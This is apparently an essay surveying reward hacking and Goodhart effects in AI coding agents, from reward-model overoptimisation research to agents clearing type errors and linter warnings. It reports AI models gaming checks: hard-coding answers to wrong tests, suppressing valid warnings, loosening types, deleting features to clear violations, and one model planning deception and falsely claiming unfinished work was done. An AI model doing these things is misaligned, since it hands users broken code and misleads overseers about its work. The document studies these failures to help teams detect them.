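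The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then confirmed its prediction up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better gold scores. Regressional Goodhart can't explain the fall in gold scores, because under the researchers' assumptions the true score always rises with the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the optimised answers no longer resemble those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, so they suspect that error and true value depend on each other, which is compatible with extremal Goodhart.

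These results are from 2022, and the optimised models were from the GPT-3 family. Gao and colleagues thought these models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that the formulas might not hold for more capable ones. The gold model was also a stand-in for people, so the experiment couldn't detect cases where its scores didn't match what people wanted.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that the problem persists across training methods and also occurs when a model only selects among finished answers.

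Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the effect of training data, which the 2022 study had not been able to describe cleanly. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is here the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimisation can't bring more gain, and only more data can. But data helps slowly. By this formula, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the best achievable gain by about 40%.

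They tested the effect of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, though a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Their judge was again a model, and they haven't yet tested the law with human preferences.

The true reward can also stay flat, rather than decline, while the proxy rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment with legal reasoning models, the proxy reward was based on surface features of the answers. It climbed from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward stayed near zero throughout.

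None of these curves predicts when a linter count will become misleading. They describe reward models, which learn from examples and become unreliable on unfamiliar answers, while a search rule keeps matching the same pattern. In both cases, though, a rising score doesn't show whether the true value is still rising.

### What decides between a small loss and a reversal

Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law weak if the true value stops short of its maximum as selection gets stricter, and strong if the true value falls to its minimum. Kwa's catastrophic case is only weak by these definitions, because the true value doesn't fall to its minimum.

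For normal distributions, they give a formula that allows the true value and the error to be correlated. If their variances are *a* and *b* and their covariance is *c*, each extra point of score brings about

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

points of true value. This is negative only if *a* + *c* is negative, which means that the measure and the aim were negatively correlated from the start. A team would have a chance to notice that before relying on the measure. A rise followed by a fall requires a relationship that changes as scores increase.

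The worst reversals occur when the most harmful changes can also get the most inflated scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the score's error averages zero and has the same variance for good and bad candidates, but extreme errors are most likely for the worst ones. Selecting for higher and higher scores then makes the true value of the chosen candidates fall without limit. A codebase could easily have this property, since repairing a payment module properly might remove five warnings, while deleting the module would remove all 400.

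A measure can correlate strongly with its aim overall even when the candidate that scores highest on it is poor. In a simulation of a recommendation system, the measure underestimated how addictive the content was, but its correlation with the aim across 100,000 settings was still 0.8. The setting with the highest measured score had a true score of 986, while the best setting had a true score of 56,539.

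A loop that stops at zero violations can't raise its score indefinitely, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case. But the loop can still apply optimisation pressure by retrying until a change passes.

Suppose a backlog has 100 easy procedures and 50 hard ones. In each attempt at an easy procedure, the agent has a 50% chance of improving the code and a 10% chance of making an empty change, which passes the check without helping. For a hard procedure, the chances are 2% and 10%. All other attempts fail the check.

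| Expected result | One attempt each | Retry until the count is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures that pass | 66 | 150 |
| Genuine improvements | 51 | 92 |
| Empty changes | 15 | 58 |

Retrying lowers the share of genuine improvements from 77% to 61%, but it also adds 41 genuine improvements. If empty changes are harmless, the team should continue until the count reaches zero. If each empty change does twice as much harm as a genuine improvement does good, the net result falls from plus 21 after one attempt each to minus 24 when the count reaches zero. Retrying breaks even when an empty change does almost as much harm as a genuine improvement does good. About 42 of the 58 empty changes are in the hard procedures, which usually pass last, so most of the harm occurs when the count is close to zero.

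## What happens to intentions nobody measured

A change that doesn't improve the code can still lower the count, so any harm it does is to things the loop doesn't measure. In most codebases, those things include nearly everything the team cares about.

A team might ask an agent to remove all uses of an old date library because it gets the hour wrong when the clocks change. The team also has requirements that nobody wrote down. Most importantly, the new code should get the hour right. Apart from that correction, invoices should show the same dates as before, and the code should be about as easy to read and run about as fast. An agent could copy the library's functions into a file called "date-helpers" and redirect every call there, which would reduce the number of library uses to zero without fixing the bug.

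Economists know this problem from contracts, which never cover every possible case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, list the usual reasons: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and it costs too much to think of everything and write it down. They argue that instructions to AI systems are incomplete for similar reasons.

The reason for the request is particularly easy to lose because removing the library is only a means of getting the hour right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a theoretical example in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or continue to the final one. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward *M*, but the agent must then spend a very long time elsewhere. If the proxy also gives an average reward of *M*/20 for staying at the intermediate goal, the agent scores best by never leaving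 it. The date-library loop is more extreme because its count gives no credit for getting the hour right.

### A model of incomplete instructions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has a person, who wants several things, and a robot, which knows about only some of them. It makes these assumptions:

- The person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and their utility *U* rises with each one.
- Only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible, where *C* also rises with each attribute. All the attributes therefore draw on the same limited resources.
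- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The robot's proxy rises with each of *J* attributes and ignores the others, where *J* is smaller than *L*.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it is as high as the limit allows.

If the robot settles in a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores ends up at its lowest value, even though the proxy doesn't penalize any of them. Suppose one were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly wouldn't affect the proxy but would free some resources, which the robot could use to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would improve the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

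For an example with two attributes, let *m* be progress on the measured task and *r* the readability of the code. Neither can fall below zero. Utility is *m* + *r*, and the shared limit is

*m*² + *r*² ≤ 100.

The loop measures only *m*. Because the attributes are squared, each extra point of an attribute uses more of the limit than the point before it.

| Stage | Progress *m* (the proxy) | Readability *r* | Utility |
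|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| Early gains | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Highest utility | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Past the peak | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Back at the starting utility | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The first step in the table gains 3.2 points of progress and loses 1.6 points of readability, which is a good trade. The last step gains 0.4 points of progress and loses 2.8 points of readability, although the proxy is still rising.

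Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give an example with the same kind of limit, in which the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of the four go into the proxy, the system eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

In the readability example, the minimum of zero keeps the loss small. The model's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of utility, the possible states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Second, at least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough. Diminishing returns usually produce the first condition, because each further gain in the measured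 attributes is worth less compared with what it uses up.

In software, version control limits how much work a team can lose. If somebody notices the damage within a month, the team can go back to last month's code and lose little more than a month's work.

### How well code fits the model

The model assumes that an attribute can always rise if another falls, but most codebases are far from the point where that trade is necessary. Replacing five copies of a calculation with one function can make a program shorter, easier to read and easier to correct. In the example, a codebase that starts with *m* at 2.8 and *r* at 5 uses only about a third of the limit, so both values could rise to 7.

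The model's robot still ends up at 10 and 0, but a loop may improve both attributes at first and start to trade one for the other only after it has made the easy improvements. A team that judges the loop by its first month could then miss the trade-off. Even when there is room for improvement, readability may not rise, because the loop gets no credit for it.

Sacrificing an unmeasured quality only sometimes helps an agent reach the measured goal. An agent migrating a program off a date library can finish sooner if it doesn't read the code around each call, so it can trade care for a faster migration. But making the program run slower usually doesn't help it remove the library. The program may slow down by accident, but nothing in the loop pushes it to run as slowly as possible.

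The biggest difference is that a refactoring loop stops at zero violations, while the model's robot continues to the highest possible score. If violations reach zero when *m* is 7, the loop stops close to the best outcome. If the last few uses of the library are so awkward that *m* must rise to 10 before violations reach zero, the loop does all the damage shown in the table.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, in their model, any gain in the proxy is a real gain if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant and the proxy reflects how the person values the others. Refactoring is meant to hold one attribute constant, the program's behaviour, and a test suite partly enforces this, but readability has no such protection.

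Their other remedy is to let the person change the proxy at regular intervals. This works over small steps if the proxy contains the attributes the person currently cares about most and the robot gives up the others only to gain something in return. HumanLayer's daily pull request, whose reviewer can correct the instructions, is similar in spirit. But if the robot may also waste resources, the person's best worst-case strategy in the model is to switch it off immediately.

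### Proxies that can't mislead

A proxy might leave things out and still never favour the worse of two options. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. They compare policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Let *J*(π) be the average true reward of policy π and *J*′(π) its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π₁ and π₂ for which

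*J*′(π₁) > *J*′(π₂) but *J*(π₁) < *J*(π₂).

A proxy is unhackable if it never ranks a worse policy above a better one, though it may rank the two as equal.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. The robot can gain a proxy point only by cleaning one more counted room, and at worst it leaves the kitchen dirty in exchange, so the true score stays the same.

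This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and does so half the time. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40% of the time. The proxy scores the first policy higher, by 0.5 to 0.4, while the owner prefers the second, by 1.4 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent can use any random policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. This holds unless the true reward itself gives every policy the same score. Because a random policy's probabilities can change by tiny amounts, wherever the proxy ties two policies that the true reward ranks differently, a small adjustment can make the proxy score the worse one higher. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't remove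 the problem.

For a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually changes the true reward until it reverses a preference between two policies. Just before the reversal, the two policies must tie, and the reward function at that point is the proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later found that the theorem needs one more condition. If each policy is represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on a single line.

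A coding agent that can write any text is much closer to the unrestricted case. A team could restrict it to choosing among ten prepared rewrites and check by hand that none lowers the count while making the code worse. They would still need to check because the theorem shows only that some suitable proxy exists, which may not be the team's count.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls unhackability "clearly too restrictive" as a basis for defining reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without serving its aim. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. Under their definition, a proxy for washing dishes is hackable if it gives no credit for solving climate change, although an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. Whether hacking happens depends on which policies the agent reaches, and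 therefore on how strongly it is pushed towards high scores.

### Optimisation pressure without training

Running a refactoring loop does not train the agent, so the model's weights, the numbers that determine its responses, stay the same throughout. Optimization pressure can still come from habits learned in earlier training, selection among many attempts, and repeated feedback within a run.

Developers often train coding models by rewarding them when their programs pass tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that a model rewarded for shortcuts can learn a general strategy of treating the check as separate from the task, and apply it to new tasks. If so, the agent already tends to treat checks this way before the team writes any.

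*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It trained two 8-billion-parameter models to correct programs over several rounds of test feedback, then gave them problems with some wrong tests and counted the edits that followed those tests at the expense of the real problem. Training raised the number from 61 to 196 for one model and from 229 to 855 for the other. When the training data included wrong tests, the numbers were only 119 and 85, respectively. The habit therefore depends on what the training rewarded, and better programming skill doesn't have to come with it.

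Selecting among a model's outputs can lower their true quality without any change to the model. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-*n* experiment, picking from more and more answers eventually lowered the true score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this effect inference-time reward hacking. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports the same problem in models that control robots, where selection from larger pools of candidate actions increasingly favoured those with over-optimistic scores.

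Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example that can be calculated exactly. A system can produce five outputs, and a single random attempt has an average true value of 0.31. The output with the highest proxy score has a true value of only 0.1, but it appears just once in 200 attempts on average. Picking the top-scoring of eight attempts raises the average true value to 0.68. Picking from 100 lowers it to 0.29, because the bad output is often among the candidates and is always picked when it appears.

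Retrying until a change passes is also selection. If honest attempts keep failing the check, the loop will discard them and keep the "date-helpers" file when it appears, because that file passes.

### In-context reward hacking

Feedback can also change what an agent does within a single run, because the model reads its earlier attempts and their results before it tries again. Researchers call the resulting failure in-context reward hacking. The context is the text a model can read when it writes its next response.

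In 2024, two research groups described how a model that repeatedly revises its work to improve one measure can make worse something the loop doesn't measure. In one study, Alexander Pan and co-authors had a model repeatedly rewrite tweets to get more engagement. The tweets became more engaging to simulated readers but also more toxic.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a score could become misleading even about the quality it was meant to measure. For five rounds, one copy of a language model scored each of 23 college application essays and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. People with a background in the humanities scored the same essays with the same rubric, without having seen the earlier versions.

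With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. When a separate copy of the model judged each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores roughly agreed with the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the repeated exchange, not just from using a model as the judge. When the writer and the judge had access to different numbers of earlier rounds, the gap between human and model scores was no longer statistically significant. The effect was weaker with GPT-4, and the human scores for its essays rose towards the end.

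A second model that reviews the refactoring can be misled in this way, unlike a search rule used as the loop's sensor. The result suggests keeping the reviewer out of the writer's conversation.

Later in 2024, *Honesty to Subterfuge*, by McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, showed that feedback can lead a model to tricks it would almost never try otherwise. In one task, a model could earn a high reward by editing a checklist to make unfinished research look finished. GPT-4o-mini never did so in 10,000 separate attempts. When the researchers told it that its reward was low and asked it to reflect before trying again, it found the trick in 2% of runs. The most susceptible of the other models found it in 97%. The task offered no honest way to get a high reward, so these figures don't indicate how often a model would cheat when it could do the work.

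Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 184 programming problems. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of 2025. For each problem, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. After each attempt, the model received one failing test and could revise its program but not the tests.

All six models in the study became less accurate. For most, accuracy fell most in the first revision, when they changed correct programs to suit a wrong test. GPT-5 then went back and forth, often undoing a bad change when the next test was correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse over the rounds, although it kept improving on the same kind of problem when all the tests were correct. The 2024 finding that the stronger model resisted better therefore doesn't seem to be a general rule. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) also found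 that agents that repeatedly optimised code often improved the visible score without improving results on hidden tasks.

Feedback can outlast a run if somebody stores it. Wahi reports that an automatic change to a prompt raised a judging model's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. HumanLayer's feedback file also carries lessons into later runs, but they come from human reviewers. With an automatic reviewer, the file could slowly fill with advice on how to pass review.

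The size of a change in a model's behaviour matters less than whether the change favours outputs that the proxy overrates. Training can therefore change behaviour the most without necessarily being the most dangerous source of pressure. Wahi gives an example with three possible outputs. One set of policies reaches about twenty times as far from the original behaviour as another, measured by KL divergence, yet its largest overestimate is smaller, at 0.33 against 0.40. This is because it moves away from the output that the proxy overrates, while the other set moves towards it.

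### Misreading an intention and ignoring it

Two agents could produce the same "date-helpers" file for different reasons. One might take the request literally and assume the team only wants to drop the library. The other might be able to explain that the hour should be right, but copy the functions anyway because the scan will pass. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that the gap is in the measure in both cases. The customer gets the same wrong hour either way, but a clearer request would help the first agent and probably not the second.

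The edits themselves give some indication. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- hard coding, where the program returns the expected answer for one particular test;
- logic overfitting, where the model bends a general rule to fit a wrong test;
- semantic drift, where the program starts to solve a different problem.

Semantic drift made up 40–70% of the errors for most models, and hard coding was relatively rare. This suggests misreading, since the models often seemed to conclude that they had misunderstood the problem. The experiment made that conclusion unusually reasonable, though, because the tests did contradict the problem. In the model whose errors rose to 855 after training, 435 were hard coding, which misreading does not easily explain because it involves writing a special case for a single test.

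Another approach is to ask the model about the instructions. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws in their instructions in 50–70% of cases. When they were then asked to criticise and rewrite those instructions, they typically reduced the flaws by more than 90%. The models could evidently recognise the problem when asked, but they may not have noticed it while doing the task, just as a programmer may spot a bug in review that they missed while writing.

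*BAITBENCH* (2026) compares two prompts for agents that repeatedly edit a machine-learning program to raise its score, in tasks with optional shortcuts. One prompt mentions only the score, and the other also warns against invalid methods such as using leaked data. If an agent takes a shortcut only when there is no warning, it may have misread the task, or it may have understood and needed an explicit order. If it takes the shortcut despite the warning, misreading is a much less likely explanation. The comparison is therefore better at detecting disregard for the task's intent than at ruling it out.

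The most direct evidence is what the model wrote before acting. McKee-Reid and colleagues published a run in which a model first reports truthfully that its checklist is incomplete. After receiving a low reward, it writes a plan to deceive the user, then claims that everything is done. The researchers had already trained this model on two easier tasks that rewarded gaming, and they caution that many other runs are less clear. In some, the model tried to finish the remaining work, although the instructions said it was too late.

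A team could run a similar experiment on its own loop. For the date library, it would tell the agent in every run that the hour must be right after the clocks change. In half the runs, it would add that a hidden test will check this. An agent that gets the hour right only when it expects the test knows what is required and is able to do it, but is working to pass the test.

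## Clearing type errors and linter warnings

Compilers and linters are convenient sensors for a refactoring loop because they run quickly, give the file and line of each problem, and report fewer problems as the agent works. Several researchers have built agents to clear these errors and warnings and then examined the resulting code, so we can compare the drop in reported problems with the changes to the program itself.

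### What the tools check

A type checker examines a program before it runs and reports code that breaks the rules of the type system, such as code that divides a customer's name by two. TypeScript adds such a checker to JavaScript. O'Reilly's *Chapter 10. Modernization and Migration* cites a 2017 study which found that TypeScript could have prevented 15% of the bugs fixed in JavaScript projects on GitHub. That is a lot for one tool, but the other 85% would have passed the type check.

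The value of a clean linter report depends on which rules the linter checks. *CodeCureAgent* (Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) ran the checking tool SonarQube, with its 479 default rules, on 132 open-source Java projects and got 95,083 warnings. Only 3% were bugs. About 95% were code smells, which are patterns that may make code harder to maintain, and maintainability is much harder to verify than whether a program crashes.

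### Ways to clear a report

Fixing the cause removes an error from the list, but so do at least five other changes.

| Change | What it does | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the cause | makes the code handle the case correctly | all of it |
| Loosen the type to "any" | turns off type checks for a value | none for that value, or for others that take their type from it |
| Cast | asserts that a value has a certain type | full protection only if the assertion is true |
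| Suppress | hides the report with a comment or setting | none against what the comment hides |
| Exclude the file | stops the tool from checking the file | none in that file |
| Delete the code | removes the problem along with whatever the code did | nothing left to protect |

Each of these can be the right choice. A programmer may know something about a value that the compiler can't infer, and some code really is dead. But the count falls whether or not the choice is right, and excluding a file can clear hundreds of reports with one line of configuration. *Quieting the Static* (2023) notes that most modern analysis tools let developers silence warnings, or skip parts of the code, through annotations and configuration files.

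### One error cleared three ways

In this TypeScript example, the question mark means that a customer may have no email address.

```ts
type Customer = { name: string; email?: string };

function loginName(customer: Customer): string {
  return customer.email.toLowerCase();
}
```

With strict checking on, the compiler reports that the address may be undefined. The program will indeed crash on the first customer without an address. Each of the following versions clears the error.

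```ts
// Handle the missing address
function loginName(customer: Customer): string | undefined {
  return customer.email?.toLowerCase();
}

// Loosen the type
function loginName(customer: any): string {
  return customer.email.toLowerCase();
}

// Suppress the error
function loginName(customer: Customer): string {
  // @ts-expect-error
  return customer.email.toLowerCase();
}
```

Only the version that handles the missing address keeps the compiler's protection. It returns `undefined` instead of crashing, and its new return type makes the compiler check that every caller handles `undefined`. If five callers don't, the error count rises from one to five, so a correct fix can temporarily make the metric worse.

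The version with "any" still crashes, and it also disables checks that used to work. The compiler would now accept a misspelt "customer.emial", or a caller that passes an invoice instead of a customer. The version with the suppression comment crashes too, but it disables fewer checks. The compiler still checks every caller and misses only mistakes on the suppressed line. If somebody later fixes that line, the compiler reports that the comment is no longer needed.

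### 633 type errors in twenty minutes

*AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) describes a system of coding agents that adds types to old JavaScript programs. Only the first of its three planned phases exists so far. That phase turns on minimal type checking. The second would require explicit types throughout, and the third would turn on strict checking, which reports errors like the missing email address.

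In phase one, agents clear each error by adding or correcting type annotations in comments. If an agent can't clear an error without changing what the program does, it inserts a "@ts-expect-error" comment. When the error looks like a real bug, the comment flags it as a possible bug for human review. Otherwise, the comment explains why the code is valid. For example, JavaScript can multiply the text "5" by 2 and get 10, but TypeScript reports an error.

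Pohle tested the system on two company-owned server programs from a platform for managing industrial facilities. Ten agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked in parallel. The figures are averages of three runs.

| | Repository A | Repository B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 75,000 | 6,000 | 81,000 |
| Type errors at the start | 570 | 63 | 633 |
| Suppressions judged necessary | 327 | 56 | 383 |
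| Avoidable suppressions | 26 | 0 | 26 |
| Time in minutes | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Cost | $22.85 | $2.08 | $24.93 |

The agents addressed all 633 errors. An experienced TypeScript developer had previously needed a full working day for the same task. Some of the avoidable suppressions came from bugs that an agent had silenced everywhere they appeared, instead of once at the source.

Dividing the 409 suppressions by the 633 errors doesn't give the share of errors suppressed, because one comment can cover several errors and a new annotation can expose errors that weren't among the original 633. The number of errors the agents fixed therefore can't be determined from these figures.

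The system protects the program's behaviour with a script that runs after every edit. The script transpiles the new TypeScript into plain JavaScript, which removes the types, and compares the result with the transpiled original. Types do nothing when the program runs, so adding one shouldn't change the JavaScript. If the JavaScript does change, the script alerts the agent. This works even for old programs without tests, and it would catch an agent that deleted a function to get rid of its errors.

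However, the comparison doesn't distinguish good annotations from useless ones, since both disappear. In the login example, the versions with "any" and the suppression would pass, and the one that prevents the crash would fail. Pohle allows for this by leaving null checks to phase three, which will rely on generated tests or manual verification. Measuring how much of the code has types, and whether those types are correct, is also future work, so nobody outside the project yet knows how many of the new annotations are just "any".

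Suppression was part of the design, and the comments explain the suppressions, so none of this is reward hacking. Phase one is supposed to produce a clean baseline in which any new error stands out, and a count of zero provides one. But a manager would be wrong to read "all errors resolved" as 633 repairs. Pohle doesn't report how many of the suppressions mark bugs, which would be a more useful number for that manager.

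### Airbnb's earlier shortcut

Companies used this approach before they had coding agents. Airbnb's *ts-migrate* converts JavaScript projects to TypeScript with codemods, which are scripts that rewrite code by fixed rules. Where the codemods can't work out a type, they use `any` under the alias `$TSFixMe`, and they add suppression comments to errors they can't resolve. Airbnb used the tool to convert applications of more than 50,000 lines in a day.

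According to its documentation, *ts-migrate* produces code that "will pass the build", but someone must follow up to improve the code's type safety. There will be many suppressions and uses of "any" to fix over time. A separate command, "reignore", does the same for a project that suddenly has many new errors, perhaps after a library update. The documentation describes fixing all of them as "ideal, but time-consuming" and offers the command as an alternative.

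The alias "$TSFixMe" seems a good idea because it can only mean unfinished work, whereas a programmer may have chosen a plain "any" on purpose. Searching for the alias gives the team a second count, which starts high and should fall only when someone replaces a loose type. However, an agent told to reduce that count could just rename the alias.

TikTok reported a similar compromise in the first round of a TypeScript migration, which covered 51 projects with 18,998 files. Of those files, 4,017 needed at least one bulk suppression. The most common suppressed error, with 10,051 cases, was a property that the compiler couldn't find. Nearly four in five files needed no suppression, so the migration gave most of the code full checking, and the team knows which files to revisit.

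### How often agents write "any"

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared TypeScript pull requests by agents and by people. Agents' pull requests added `any` 2.16 times on average, nine times the human average of 0.24. Agents also used more type assertions (casts) and more non-null assertions, which mark a value as never missing. Yet projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of the human ones.

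The data come from AIDev, a large collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. Lee and colleagues started with 33,596 pull requests by agents and 5,080 by people. They filtered these with text patterns, then had GPT-4o pick out those that actually changed types, which left 545 by agents and 269 by people. They checked the filters against 50 pull requests that two researchers had labelled by hand.

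The acceptance figures are less surprising once the rejections are included. Projects rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and 2.6% of the human ones, leaving about 12% and 72% undecided. Among decided pull requests, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the human ones. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because a project may leave a poor human contribution open out of politeness. But the agents' overall acceptance rate, 1.8 times the human rate, is only weak evidence that reviewers accept loose types without much scrutiny.

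The ninefold difference is more reliable, but it compares averages per pull request, not per line, so larger changes would contain more of everything. Agents also used a wider range of advanced type features, averaging 5.5 to 6.7 different ones per pull request against 2.7 for people. That could reflect larger changes, more work on types, or a tendency to write elaborate code.

The difference is also uneven across pull requests and agents. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32, meaning that the averages are about a third of a standard deviation apart. This implies a standard deviation of around six additions. Since a pull request can't add fewer than zero, most of the additions probably come from a minority of pull requests that each add many. Cursor added "any" about two and a half times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

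Agents and people may have had different tasks. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the same collection, notes that the five agents fit into developers' work in different ways, which affects the tasks they get. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests. Lee and colleagues downloaded the data in October 2025, before the newest models were released.

The researchers conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. This is plausible, but the study counted what agents wrote without examining why they wrote it. To test the explanation, someone would have to check whether each "any" appeared just after a type error and cleared it.

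### Deciding which warnings to silence

An agent that may suppress warnings needs some way of deciding when to do so. CodeCureAgent, the system by Joos and colleagues, makes this a separate step. One agent investigates each SonarQube warning and answers three questions:

- whether the rule really applies here;
- whether the programmer may have broken it on purpose;
- whether anyone could fix it without breaking something.

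One agent classifies each warning as true or false. A second agent fixes the true ones and suppresses the false ones, usually with a comment that silences all SonarQube warnings on that line.

In one project, SonarQube flagged a private field for removal because it appeared to be unused. But a library used the field to generate code, so removing it would have broken the program. A loop that had to clear every warning and could not suppress any would have either broken the code or never finished. A later version of SonarQube fixed this false positive.

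Every change must pass three checks. The project has to build, the warning has to disappear without new ones appearing, and the tests have to pass. If a change fails, the agent gets the reason and tries again. Joos and colleagues call a change "plausible" if it passes all three checks. They tested the system with GPT-4.1 mini on 1,000 warnings from 106 projects, and 968 of the changes were plausible. Each warning took about four minutes and cost three cents.

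One of the researchers then inspected 291 of the warnings by hand, one for each rule, and discussed unclear cases with the others.

| | Warnings called true | Warnings called false |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible changes, all 1,000 warnings | 665 of 696 (95.6%) | 303 of 304 (99.7%) |
| Correct classification, inspected warnings | 186 of 191 (97.4%) | 81 of 100 (81%) |
| Correct change, inspected warnings | 170 of 191 (89%) | 81 of 100 (81%) |

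Overall, 86.3% of the inspected changes were correct. The suppressions passed the automatic checks almost every time, yet 19 of the 100 that the researcher inspected silenced a valid warning. The checks could hardly have caught these, because a suppression comment doesn't break the build or make a test fail, and it removes the warning whether or not the warning was valid.

Joos and colleagues regard a wrong suppression as a safer mistake than a wrong fix, because it doesn't change the program's behaviour, while a wrong fix may break it. This is true in the short term, but a wrong suppression can later be worse than doing nothing, because it removes the warning from the list. The next reader then sees a clean result, as with the scanners that leave suppressed findings out of their reports.

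The checks helped with actual fixes. With all of them switched off, 249 of the 1,000 changes were ones the full set would have rejected. That number was 123 with only the build check and 9 with every check except the tests. In this experiment, rerunning the linter caught far more bad changes than the tests did, though a project with few tests would also produce this pattern.

### Clearing more errors and breaking more code

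A change can also satisfy a checker without suppressing warnings and still do harm. In *LLM-Based Repair of Static Nullability Errors*, Karimipour, Joos and colleagues (2025) studied Java code that may use "null", the value for "nothing here", where it needs a real object. The checker NullAway looks for these mistakes, which crash programs. In twelve open-source projects, 1,119 errors remained after another tool had added all the annotations it could.

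The researchers built NullRepair, a system that follows a flowchart based on how people had resolved 200 such errors. Before writing a fix, it looks for places in the same project that already handle the value safely and gives them to the model as examples. For comparison, the researchers tested the same model, GPT-5.1, with a single prompt per error and, separately, as a general coding agent.

| | Errors cleared | Projects with failing tests |
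|---|---|---|
| NullRepair | 63% | 2 of 12 |
| Single prompt | 72% | 8 of 12 |
| General coding agent | 78% | 8 of 12 |

A team that looked only at the error count would choose the general agent, but a manual assessment found NullRepair's changes more likely to be acceptable without further work. In the two projects where NullRepair's changes broke tests, at least 98% of the tests still passed.

The difference comes partly from how the simpler methods clear errors. In one project, a function searched for a communication channel and returned null if it found none. NullAway reported an error because the function was declared never to return null. Both simpler methods cleared the error by replacing the null with an exception, a signal that stops the program unless other code handles it. But another function checked for that null before creating a new channel, so after the change every attempt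 to create one failed. NullRepair used up its budget on this error and proposed nothing. The table counts that as a failure, though it was better than breaking channel creation.

NullRepair's individual changes also caused new errors more often, in about 20% of cases compared with 14% for the other two methods. Karimipour and colleagues suggest that NullRepair attempts deeper changes, while the simpler methods tend to make small ones that silence the report. This fits the login example, where the real fix exposed problems in the callers.

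### Deleting the code with the problem in it

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) measured how often agents clear a violation by removing the feature that contains it. The study used 25 pull requests in ten open-source projects. Each pull request added a small feature with one or more planted defects, most of which broke a project rule, such as a ban on console output in service code. Three Claude models worked on every pull request five times on their own and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, so an independent replication would be valuable.

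CodeAssure normally also reports when an agent has deleted a file that the pull request added. Wynter ran the experiment with and without this check. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the defects disappeared along with at least part of the feature.

| Model | Alone | With findings, no deletion check | With findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 | 19 | 7 |
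| Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 | 17 | 0 |

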